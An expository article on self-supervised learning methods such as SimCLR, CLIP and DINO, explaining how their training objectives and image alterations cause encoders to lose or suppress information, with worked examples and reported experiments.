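# Self-supervised learning and the gaps it leaves in learned representations

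## Self-supervised learning and gaps in what it represents

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model without human labels, using training targets that come from the data itself. For example, a program hides a word in a sentence or cuts two pieces out of one photograph, and training adjusts the model until it can supply the word or match the pieces. Because nobody has to label the data, the method scales to enormous collections of text and images. It underlies the language models behind chatbots and many image models that other software relies on.

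Engineers usually have little interest in the training task itself. They want the encoder it produces, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers. This list is the input's representation, or embedding, and later systems use it in place of the original photograph or sentence. The job they use it for, such as sorting holiday pictures or outlining a tumour, is the downstream task. Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024), in *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that this leaves the goal of training poorly defined, because a representation that works for one downstream task may fail on another. An encoder that separates dogs from bicycles very well may keep little information about lighting, position or orientation.

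### Four kinds of training target

Take a photograph of a red bicycle leaning on a brick wall. SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, makes two views of it, that is, two altered copies. Each view is a random crop, resized, with its colours distorted and some blur added, so one might show a greenish front wheel and the other a soft-edged saddle. The program does the same to every photograph in a batch of N, which gives 2N views. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that into a second list of numbers, z. Training then compares the z lists by cosine similarity:

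$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. It is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96. The arrows' lengths don't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) score exactly 1. Researchers also use the measure on trained encoders to find inputs with suspiciously similar embeddings, such as "CLIP-blind pairs", which are visibly different images with nearly identical embeddings.

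For two views i and j of the same photograph, SimCLR's loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where k runs over all the other views in the batch and τ, the temperature, sets how heavily the most similar views count. The loss is small only if the two bicycle views are much closer to each other than to everything else. With a batch of 8,192 photographs, each view has one match and 16,382 non-matches. An objective of this type, which pulls views of one input together and pushes different inputs apart, is a contrastive loss.

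*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which also uses a contrastive loss but pairs each image with its caption instead of with another view of the image. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. In a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The model was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet.

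People wrote those captions, though not as labels for a model, so the literature disagrees about what to call CLIP. Bizeul and colleagues list it among self-supervised methods, while Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) class it as weakly supervised in *DINOv3*. Radford and colleagues had already noticed that four earlier papers on learning from images and text each used a different term for their methods: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Whatever the name, CLIP's training signal comes from the captions. If captions of bicycles seldom mention which way the bicycle faces, training does little to make the embedding encode that direction.

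DINO doesn't compare the photograph with other photographs. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, describe it as self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network with the same architecture. The program cuts two large crops and several small ones from the bicycle photograph, again with colour changes and blur. The student processes all the crops, the teacher processes only the large ones, and the loss compares the student's output for one crop with the teacher's output for a different crop. The student therefore learns to match its output for a small crop showing only spokes to the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the scene.

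The teacher has no training signal of its own. After each step its weights θₜ move slightly towards the student's weights θₛ:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. The obvious danger is collapse, in which both networks produce the same output for every image and agree perfectly about nothing. DINO avoids it with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring keeps one dimension from dominating, and sharpening keeps the output from going uniformly flat.

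DINO's networks divide an image into small squares, called patches, and produce a feature for each patch and an output for the whole image. The original loss applies to the whole-image output. DINOv2 adds a second loss, described in *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026). The program masks some of the student's patches, and the student has to match the features that the teacher produces at those positions from the unmasked image. DINOv3 scales this method up to 7 billion parameters and adds a training phase that stops the patch features from degrading.

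That second loss is a case of masked prediction, which was used on text before it was applied to images. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, give the example of BERT, a language model that predicts the missing word in "I like ___ sprouts" from the words on both sides. Similarly, masked autoencoders rebuild the pixels of an image's hidden patches from the visible ones. Other methods predict the representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, argue that these methods belong in a separate category because rebuilding pixels can bias training towards low-level detail.

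In next-token prediction, a model predicts each token in a text using only the tokens before it. A token can be a whole word or part of one, so given "I like Brussels", the model predicts "sprouts" or the first piece of it. GPT models are trained this way, and *Bootstrapping your behavior* (2025) notes that the objective has become the de facto standard for pretraining large language models.

### Testing what an encoder carries

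Success at the training task is a poor guide to the quality of the representation. Chen and colleagues trained one version of SimCLR without scaling the vectors to equal length, and another with that scaling and a well-chosen temperature. The unscaled version picked out the matching view more often (92.1% of the time, against 87.8%), but its encoder was less accurate when used to classify photographs (57.0%, against 64.4%).

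In a linear probe, researchers freeze the encoder's weights, run labelled images through it, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the representations alone. The classifier can only compute a weighted sum of the representation's numbers for each label and pick the label with the highest sum. If it does well, the information must be in the representation in a fairly accessible form. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, on which the largest SimCLR encoder scored 76.5% in 2020 and the best DINO encoder scored 80.1% a year later.

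Besides image categories, Chen and colleagues tested whether the learned representations still recorded how an image had been altered. They added rotations of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to the training views, so the loss pushed upright and sideways copies together. They then trained small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes, to tell the four rotations apart. These networks scored 25.6% using the projection head's output, where guessing gives 25%, and 67.6% using the encoder's own output, one stage earlier. This is a good reason to discard the projection head after training, which is standard practice with SimCLR. It also means that the objective alone is not enough to determine what information an encoder has lost.

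Probes can mislead whether they fail or succeed. A failed probe may only show that a linear classifier is too simple to extract the information, or that it was badly tuned. Caron and colleagues saw large swings in accuracy when they changed the learning rate, so they also classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours. A successful probe shows that a classifier trained for that one purpose can find the information, but not that the larger system around the encoder uses it.

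### Representational gaps and their causes

A representational gap is a set of inputs, or a distinction between inputs, that a representation does not capture in usable form. Gaps have at least three causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Some gaps come from the training data. An encoder trained on street photographs from a city where it never snows has no examples from which to learn features for a snowplough. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, calculate the chance of such an omission for classifiers that share training data. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, a random sample of m examples contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. For an object that appears in one of every 10,000 images, this probability is about 37% with 10,000 images and under 1% with 50,000. Because a snowplough resembles other trucks,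 the encoder may still represent it sensibly without having seen one. Where a gap does arise, more or better-chosen data is the natural thing to try.

More data will not help much where the objective never rewarded the distinction. For example, SimCLR and DINO both blur some of their training views, which pushes blurred and sharp copies of an image towards the same output. This suits object classification, because a blurred bicycle is still a bicycle. But if a car's camera is blurred by mud, the car should slow down or clean the lens. If the embedding of a smeared street matches that of a clear one, a safety monitor that receives only embeddings cannot detect the difference. Adding blurred photographs to the training set would only give the objective more pairs to merge. How much information about blur a particular encoder has discarded needs to be measured, given how much information about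 rotation survived in SimCLR.

Bizeul and colleagues describe the general case in terms of content and style. Content is what two views of an input share, and style is whatever differs between them, such as the orientation of an object in an image and its mirror image. They predict that objectives like SimCLR's pull the representations of related views together until the style information is lost. Consistent with this, when they reconstructed images of digits and clothing from such representations, the orientation was often wrong. Training can also waste capacity by leaving some dimensions of the embedding unused (dimensional collapse).

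In other cases, information can be recovered from the encoder's output, but the larger system does not use it. Suppose someone photographs a road sign and asks a vision-language model, a language model that receives images through a vision encoder, which way the arrow points. The model answers "left" when the arrow points right, yet a linear probe on the encoder's output distinguishes left from right almost every time. The arrow's direction is unused information, whereas missing information cannot be recovered from the encoder's output at all. Both problems can lead to the same wrong answer, but they need different repairs. Missing information calls for a change to the encoder or a second source of input, while unused information may need only better training of the part that reads the encoder's output.

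A vision-language model's answers alone seldom show whether its image encoder fails to represent something or the rest of the model fails to use it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares two families of these models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4, and finds that they fail on the same spatial tasks. The families have different language networks and different adapters connecting these to the image encoder, but their encoders share a common design. The encoder is therefore a plausible cause of the failures, but so is the way both families read its features. Separating the two requires a test on the encoder itself.

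### Why a gap in a shared encoder matters

Training a large encoder is expensive, so many teams build on the same few, and Siméoni and colleagues recommend DINOv3 because one frozen encoder can serve many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2021 that every system adapted from a shared model inherits its defects. If a frozen encoder gives a smeared street image and a clear one the same numbers, no system that works from those numbers alone can tell them apart, however many labels its builders collect. Average accuracy can hide the problem. If one street image in 200 is smeared and the system gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy drops by at most half a percentage point. A second product adds little protection if it runs on the same encoder.

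Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured this kind of dependence in medical images. They froze 11 public encoders, some self-supervised and some not, and trained simple classifiers on top to outline polyps, heart chambers, brain tumours and parts of the eye. They scored each test case by how well the outline overlapped with the correct one. Pairs of systems that shared an encoder, or used two sizes of DINOv2, did well and badly on much the same cases. Their scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task, compared with 0.23 to 0.68 for other pairs. The difference remained after an adjustment for how hard each case was. When roughly the worst third of scores were counted as failures, groups of four distinct encoders were equivalent to only 1.56 to 2.92 independent ones. Retraining the encoders for the task narrowed the difference between the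 two kinds of pair where it was tried, but it did not reliably make the groups more independent.

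## Which face attributes survive training on paired views

An encoder trained on pairs of altered face photographs, without labels for smiles, glasses or hair colour, may not retain the information needed to recognise them later. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how much of each attribute should remain in the embedding. This amount depends on how reliably the attribute appears in both views of a face and on how many numbers the embedding contains.

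An encoder trained on recoloured faces might register a smile but lose hair colour. The paper's introduction gives this as an illustration, and the paper reports no measurement of it.

### Stability across two views

To illustrate the formula with something simpler than faces, suppose each image shows one object, either square or round and either red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. A program makes a view by flipping the shape with probability 0.1 and the colour with probability 0.4, then makes a second view of the same image with new random flips. In real training, a tight crop can have a similar effect by hiding a smile.

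If the first view shows a square, the original was a square with probability 0.9, so the second view shows a square with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If a square scores +1 and a circle −1, the second view's average score is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Starting from a circle gives −0.64. The best prediction of the second view's shape score is therefore 0.64 times the first view's score. The same calculation for colour gives a factor of 0.04, because when the first view is red, the second is red only 52% of the time.

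The two-view operator, T, does this for any number f that one can compute from a view:

$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\right]$$

The operator T takes a function f and returns, for each first view x, the average value of f over the second views that could accompany x. T only rescales some functions, so that Tψ = λψ. These functions are its eigenfunctions, or modes, and the eigenvalue λ measures how stable each mode is across views. An eigenvalue of 1 means the mode always has the same value on both views, and 0 means the first view doesn't help predict the mode's value on the second.

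In the toy example, shape has eigenvalue 0.64 and colour 0.04. The product of the two scores is a third mode, with eigenvalue 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.0256. If red scores +1, this product is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for red circles and blue squares. Because there are only four kinds of image, any function of a view is a constant plus a mixture of these three modes.

### Why the most stable modes win

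Luthra and colleagues analyse an encoder F that turns each view into r numbers. Training maximises the average agreement between the two views' outputs:

$$\max_F\ \sum_{k=1}^{r} \mathbb{E}\left[F_k(X^{(1)})\,F_k(X^{(2)})\right]$$

where F_k is the k-th of the r numbers. Training must also keep the features centred and whitened, which means that each number averages zero, has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the rest. Without these constraints, the encoder could increase agreement by making its outputs larger, or by repeating its best feature r times.

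Each output can be written as a weighted sum of modes. Whitening makes the squared weights in each output add up to 1, so the total across all r outputs is r. Because the outputs are uncorrelated, the squared weights on any single mode add up to at most 1 across the outputs. A mode with total squared weight s adds λs to the agreement, where λ is its eigenvalue. Agreement is therefore highest when the r modes with the largest eigenvalues each have a total squared weight of 1 and the rest have none. If the rth largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next, no other set of modes does equally well.

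With r = 1 in the toy example, an encoder that uses its single output only for shape gets an agreement of 0.64, while one that splits it evenly between shape and colour gets 0.34. The encoder should therefore ignore colour, even though colour carries over slightly from one view to the other. With a second output, it should encode colour too. If the program flipped colour with probability 0.5, colour's eigenvalue would be 0, and encoding it would not improve the objective at any width.

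*Contextures* (2025), Runtian Zhai's doctoral thesis, already contains a proof of the selection result, that an objective of this kind extracts the top modes. Luthra and colleagues use this result to work out what happens to a particular task. They also show that two idealised relatives of the objective select the same modes. The first replaces strict whitening with a penalty, as VICReg and Barlow Twins do, and the second predicts one view's representation from that of the other view.

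### Captured posterior energy

Here, a task is a label Y that is +1 or −1 for the original image, with both values equally common. The posterior score η(x) is the average of Y given the view x. For shape, it is 0.8 when the view shows a square and −0.8 when it shows a circle. For colour, it is only ±0.2, because a view is poor evidence of the original colour.

Captured posterior energy, B, is the mean square of the part of η that a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs can reproduce. At the optimum it is

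$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2, \qquad \beta_j = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)]$$

Each β measures how much the task overlaps with one of the modes the encoder kept. The encoder loses any overlap with the modes it discarded. At rank r = 1, B is 0.8² = 0.64 for shape and 0 for colour, since an object's shape carries no information about its colour.

| | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a view flips it | 0.1 | 0.4 |
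| Eigenvalue | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| B at rank 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| B at rank 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| B at rank 1, tested on unaltered images | 1 | 0 |
| B at rank 2, tested on unaltered images | 1 | 1 |

Colour scores 0.04 at rank 2, even though the encoder now keeps everything that a view contains about it. A low B can mean that the encoder dropped the attribute or that the views never showed it clearly. Dividing B by the mean square of η distinguishes these cases by giving the fraction of the available signal that the encoder kept, which is 1 for colour at rank 2. Testing on unaltered images also removes the ambiguity in this example. Luthra and colleagues tested on unaltered photographs.

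B = 0 does not always mean that information is missing, either. Like a linear probe, B misses information that no weighted sum of the encoder's outputs can recover. Suppose an encoder has two outputs, one for shape and one for the product of shape and colour. No weighted sum of these gives colour, so B is 0, but multiplying them together recovers it exactly.

### From B to classification errors

For whitened features, B also determines how much two classes overlap along the line that joins their averages. The two averages each lie at a distance √B from zero, on opposite sides, so they are 2√B apart. The total variance along the line is 1, of which the gap between the averages accounts for B. This leaves a variance of 1 − B within the classes. Luthra and colleagues define the directional spread as the sum of the two classes' variances divided by the squared distance between their averages:

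$$\tilde V = \frac{2(1-B)}{4B} = \frac{1-B}{2B}$$

For shape at rank 1, the spread is 0.36/1.28, or about 0.28. A direct count gives the same value. Views of squares have an average output of 0.8 and views of circles have an average of −0.8, each with a variance of 0.36. The sum of the variances, 0.72, divided by the squared difference between the averages, 1.6², is about 0.28. For colour, the averages are equal, so the spread is infinite.

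The practical question is how well someone could classify images from a handful of labels. Take m labelled examples of each class, average their embeddings, and assign each new image to the class with the nearer average. Luthra and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

$$1 - B + \frac{r-B}{m} + \frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}$$

With unlimited labels, only the first term of the bound remains, which is 0.36 for shape at rank 1. The true error is 0.1, because the classifier predicts whatever shape the view shows and one view in ten shows the wrong shape. With one label per class, the bound is 0.94 and the true error is 0.18 (if ties are broken by a coin flip). The bound doesn't drop below chance until there are five labels per class. It is loose because the proof uses only means and variances, so a high bound on a task doesn't mean the true error is high.

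The bound is still far tighter than earlier bounds of its type. For the male/female label on face photographs, the bound for one encoder is 0.490 with one example per class and 0.161 with 500. Three earlier bounds give values between 2 and 162 with 500 examples, which are too large to be informative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### What the face experiment measured

The photographs came from CelebA, which has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people, each picture labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Luthra and colleagues trained two encoders on it from scratch, one with W-MSE, which enforces the whitening that the theory assumes, and one with VICReg. They also used three public encoders pretrained on ImageNet: another VICReg model, a Barlow Twins model and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of an image. For each attribute, they discarded photographs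 until yes and no were equally common, then estimated B at a range of ranks.

B differed widely between attributes. For the best-captured ones, it came close to 1 at moderate ranks, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. The attributes also differed in how quickly B rose with rank and where it levelled off.

Some of the face information in an encoder's outputs does not come from training. A network with random weights also computes its outputs from the pixels, and a weighted sum of hundreds of them can capture a fair amount about a face. Luthra and colleagues therefore ran the same measurement on matched untrained encoders. The trained encoders scored higher across a broad range of ranks.

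The paper is less specific about which attributes survive than its title suggests. It groups the results into the top one, five and ten attributes and all 40, and its text never identifies the ones that did worst. The male/female label is a partial exception, because the paper gives an error bound of 0.161 for it. The bound can never be smaller than 1 − B, so B for this label was above 0.83.

Hair colour may well have survived too. Training for the two CelebA encoders shifted hue by at most 5% of the colour wheel and turned only one view in ten grey. Black and blond hair would usually still look different after these changes, so hair colour should be fairly stable across views. Stronger augmentation could give a different result.

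To test the link with stability, Luthra and colleagues passed augmented pairs of faces through each encoder and found the directions in its output that agreed best across the pair. They kept those with an eigenvalue of at least a thousandth of the largest. For the ImageNet-pretrained encoders, this left 763 of 2,048 directions in VICReg, 806 of 2,048 in Barlow Twins and 263 of 1,280 in I-JEPA. The median discrepancy between B calculated from these directions alone and B from the full output was below 0.05 for these encoders, so the unstable directions were of little use for reading the attributes.

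This agreement between the two measurements is decent evidence about where attribute information sits in an encoder's output, but weaker evidence about what training removed. An attribute the encoder had already lost would be missing from both measurements, so they would agree perfectly. For the two encoders trained on CelebA, the retained directions covered nearly the whole space, so agreement was to be expected. I-JEPA was never trained on augmented pairs of this kind.

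A second check has a similar weakness. The directional spread calculated from B on one half of the data closely matched the spread measured on the other half, over more than two orders of magnitude. The formula is an algebraic identity for any whitened features, including those of an untrained network, so the match shows that the estimates are sound but doesn't explain why training favours some attributes.

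The theory assumes unlimited data, training that reaches the best possible solution, whitened features and two views that are independent given the original image. Actual encoders fall short of these assumptions, and some do not use all their dimensions. The theory also requires tasks to be binary and balanced. When only one face in 50 has an attribute, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, so the attribute is harder to detect reliably in use than in a test set where half the faces have it.

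The face experiment did not compare encoders that differ only in how the program alters the views. The W-MSE and VICReg encoders trained on CelebA used the same alterations. Testing whether an alteration causes the loss of an attribute requires training with and without that alteration.

### Adding rotation to the training views

Xiao, Wang and colleagues had run that comparison six years earlier in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020). They used MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR that keeps a queue of earlier embeddings as non-matches. They trained it on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, with and without random rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Then they froze each encoder and trained linear probes to recognise the object and to identify which of four orientations the photograph was in. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the orientation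 task.

| Training | Rotation accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotated views | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo with the same rotation for both views | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues' method with rotated views | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Rotating the views lowered the score on the rotation task by 17.8 points and on object recognition by only 1.6. Testing the new encoder on object recognition alone would show the small drop but miss how much worse it had become at telling which way is up, the one ability that matters for software that turns photographs upright.

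The third row of the table doesn't fit the theory as well. When both views have the same rotation, orientation is stable across the pair, so the two-view account suggests that the encoder should keep it. But rotation accuracy barely recovered. The encoder may have learned other shared features instead because they were easier. Training on rotated photographs may also have removed the main clue to orientation, which is that ordinary photographs are nearly always upright. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that making an attribute stable across views is not always enough to preserve it.

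The accuracy of 43.3% is well above chance, so the representation still contained some information about rotation. In SimCLR, too, small neural networks could predict rotation from the output of an encoder trained with rotated views. Xiao and colleagues used only linear probes, which may have missed some of the remaining information.

### The evidence on colour

Xiao and colleagues did not test colour as directly. They inferred its importance from tasks where it ought to help, such as telling bird, flower and other species apart. When they gave a classifier colour-sensitive features in addition to features that ignore all the alterations, its accuracy on 1,010 species rose from 38.5% to 42.9%. This gain does not clearly show the value of colour, because adding rotation-sensitive features instead raised accuracy to 41.4%, and adding texture-sensitive ones raised it to 43.0%. Each addition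 also gave the classifier more numbers, so part of the gain may come from the larger input alone.

In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) compared recipes for altering the training images. They trained small SimCLR encoders on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species and identified test images by their nearest neighbours. Their best recipe, which included colour jitter, a reduction in the number of colour levels, and geometric changes such as shearing, scored 10.35%. Adding greyscale conversion lowered the score to 9.83%, and adding blur instead lowered it to 8.76%. These drops fit the idea that leaf texture and colour matter for identifying plants, but they are small, and Moummad and colleagues give a single figure for each recipe, without error bars.

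*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a more dramatic case from outside self-supervised learning, a robot-control model trained on altered images to make it robust to changes in lighting. On one set of tasks, the model succeeded 90.5% of the time with greyscale input, almost the same as with colour, whereas the unaltered baseline's success rate fell to near zero. Ignoring colour did not hurt performance there because the benchmark rarely required the robot to tell apart two objects of the same shape by colour. The greyscale test shows that the model did not need colour for those tasks, but not whether colour was missing from its internal representation or merely unused.

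### Separate embedding spaces

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, Leave-one-out Contrastive Learning (LooC), puts several projection heads on one shared encoder, each producing its own embedding space. One space ignores all the alterations, while each of the others remains sensitive to one of them.

For rotation and colour, the program makes four views of a photograph. The first is the reference. The second has its own random rotation and recolouring, the third copies the reference's rotation but not its colours, and the fourth copies the colours but not the rotation. In the general space, the loss pulls the reference towards the second view. In the colour space, it pulls the reference towards the fourth view, which has matching colours, and pushes it away from the other two. The rotation space works the same way with the third view. To keep the loss low in all three spaces, the shared encoder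 has to retain both orientation and colour.

The method worked as intended for rotation, reaching 65.2% accuracy compared with 43.3% for MoCo trained on rotated views. It even beat MoCo trained without rotation.

A fair estimate is that LooC's separate spaces improved results on the 1,010 species by about 2.5 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues report a gain of around 10 points, from 36.2% for MoCo to 46.1% for the version of LooC that joins all the spaces together, but that MoCo model had only one head and had trained without rotation. When they gave MoCo several heads and rotation, colour and texture changes, it reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for LooC with the same alterations.

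Keeping more information can also reduce accuracy. Adding texture-sensitive features helped identify species but lowered accuracy on photographs with noise, blur and other corruption from 48.0% to 44.1%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this drop to the classifier's reliance on texture, which it learned from clean photographs and which corruption disrupts. An encoder meant for bad weather may work better if it ignores fine texture.

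LooC also requires a list of the alterations that might matter. Nobody can reserve a space for a distinction they haven't thought of.

### Which alterations to use

Leaving out colour changes during training can backfire, even when colour matters for the task. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour without learning much about the objects. Recolouring the views prevents this. In Moummad and colleagues' plant experiment, cropping and flipping alone scored 3.70%, far below every recipe that included colour jitter. Recolouring also works poorly by itself. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites a linear-probe accuracy of 18.8% with colour distortion alone and 56.3% when it is combined with cropping.

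In principle, one could choose alterations to suit the task. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) presents a theorem that gives the best alterations for producing a desired representation, for a mathematically tractable class of models. But one must know the desired representation in advance, and a shared encoder has to serve tasks that nobody has specified yet.

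With enough data, most of the alterations may be unnecessary. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained DINOv2 with only cropping and masking, leaving out the colour changes, blur, flips and random resizing. Trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, the encoder reached 84.0% on the standard ImageNet test. It also beat an encoder trained with all the alterations on five of six medical and satellite datasets not used in training. On one set of chest X-rays, it scored 82.5 compared with 80.0, on a scale where 50 is chance.

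They also trained a version that applied the same colour changes and blur to every view of an image, which varied the training images without training the encoder to ignore the variation. It did nearly as well as the full recipe on ImageNet and better on most of the medical data. This suggests that, at large scale, alterations help mainly by adding variety to the training set. However, sharing the alterations across views made the encoder only slightly more sensitive to them, with the average cosine similarity between altered copies of an image falling from 0.69 to 0.64.

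Removing alterations can also reduce accuracy. On traffic signs, it fell from 80.3% with the full recipe to 76.3% with only cropping and resizing. Even the simplest recipe includes cropping, so a detail such as an earring in a photograph of a face can still appear in one view and be missing from the other.

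## How an easy feature suppresses a harder one in contrastive learning

MoCo scored poorly on rotation even though it was trained on pairs of views with matching rotations. This may be a case of feature suppression, in which an encoder learns some of the features that two views share and ignores others. A suppressed feature reaches the encoder intact, whereas recolouring scrambles colour information before the encoder receives it.

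Suppose a wildlife camera prints a frame number in several places on every picture. An encoder can match two crops of the same picture by the number alone, so it may never learn to tell a deer from a fox.

### How one feature can use up the loss

SimCLR's loss is a version of InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. For a view, its match and m non-matches, usually called negatives, InfoNCE is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}\right]$$

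where s⁺ is the view's cosine similarity to its match, each s⁻ is its similarity to one negative, and τ is the temperature. The fraction is the match's share of the total. Only the similarities enter the formula, and it makes no difference which feature of the image produced them.

If each photograph in a batch of 1,024 has one of K equally likely images of handwritten digits pasted on it, then on average 1,023/K of the other photographs carry the same digit image as a given photograph. Training compares a view of that photograph with its match and with one view of each of the other 1,023. An encoder that recognises only the exact digit image gives the same embedding to the match and to every view that carries the same digit image.

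If c negatives tie with the match, and the temperature is so low that the other negatives add almost nothing, the match's share is 1/(1 + c). The loss is then ln(1 + c) nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its average over many batches is at most ln(1 + 1,023/K). The table's last column gives the corresponding bound for an encoder that also recognises which of 1,000 equally common kinds of object the photograph shows.

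| Digit images (K) | Average number of ties | Loss, digit only | Loss, digit and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 4.6 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 0.017 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

An encoder that can't tell any images apart has a loss of ln 1,024, or 6.9. With ten digit images, encoding the digit lowers the loss to 4.6, and encoding the objects as well would remove nearly all of the rest. With 60,000 digit images, encoding the digit alone lowers the loss to about 0.02, so learning the objects would barely reduce it further.

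SimCLR uses both views of every other photograph as negatives, which raises the bound to 5.3 for 10 digit images and to 0.03 for 60,000. If some digit images were more common than others, ties would be more frequent and recognizing the objects would reduce the loss more.

The low temperature also affects the loss. At τ = 0.2, a match with similarity 1 has only 148 times the weight of an unrelated negative with similarity 0, so a thousand such negatives keep the loss near 2.1 even for an encoder that never confuses two images. But this minimum is the same whichever feature the encoder uses, and with 60,000 digit images, the digit-only encoder's loss is less than 0.01 above it.

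An encoder that recognised every photograph and ignored the digits could reach an equally low loss, so the arithmetic explains why training can stop after one feature, but not why that feature is the digit.

### Digits pasted on ImageNet photographs

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, created almost exactly this situation. Their DigitOnImageNet dataset adds nine copies of a digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at fixed positions on each ImageNet photograph. SimCLR then crops and recolours the image as usual, so both views will often contain the digit. Chen, Luo and Li varied the number of different digit images from one to 60,000, trained encoders with batches of 1,024, and used linear probes to test recognition of digits and objects.

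As the number of digit images grew, the probes became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects. This happened at all three temperatures tested. A network trained on the same pictures with ImageNet's object labels was hardly affected, so the digits had not made the objects unrecognisable.

Larger batches made little difference. This is roughly as expected, because with 60,000 digit images, the loss from using the digit alone is at most 0.13 even at a batch size of 8,192.

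*Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a simpler version of the test, which adds a digit to a small colour photograph as a fourth colour channel. A probe on SimCLR's encoder identified the digit 99% of the time and the object 10% of the time, no better than guessing among the ten kinds of object. A second comparison in the paper puts SimCLR's object accuracy at 29%, so the exact figure deserves little weight. MoCo-v2 did much better on objects, at 77%, and identified the digit 98% of the time.

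Chen, Luo and Li also placed two digits on one canvas, 112 pixels wide. They kept one digit at 20 pixels and enlarged the other. They then tested their probes on recognising a single digit on an otherwise empty canvas, so a low score could not come from clutter in the test image.

| Width of the larger digit in training | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit, SimCLR at τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
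| Small digit, SimCLR at τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Small digit, trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Larger digit, SimCLR at τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it at the higher temperature. Competition between the digits is the most likely explanation for most of the drop. Random crops sometimes miss the small digit, but they do so equally often whether the other digit is 20 or 80 pixels wide. A large digit can also cover a small one, but this apparently happens too rarely to noticeably lower the accuracy of the network trained with labels.

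In a third test, they attached a random number to each image as extra channels that were identical in both views. Ten bits can give every image in a batch of 1,024 its own number. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make encoders ignore the photograph completely. Changing the contrastive loss, the batch size or MoCo's queue of negatives did not prevent this.

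The random numbers had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by compressing its input and rebuilding it. This difference from contrastive learning makes sense, since a model can't rebuild a picture from its identifying number. Enlarging the embedding doesn't replace the requirement to rebuild the input. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) reports that SimCLR did no better on a dataset of moving digits when its feature dimension doubled from 512 to 1,024.

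All of these datasets are artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge. Photographs rarely come with a clean, unique number attached. The experiments show that suppression can happen and can be total, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### Why a low loss does not rule out suppression

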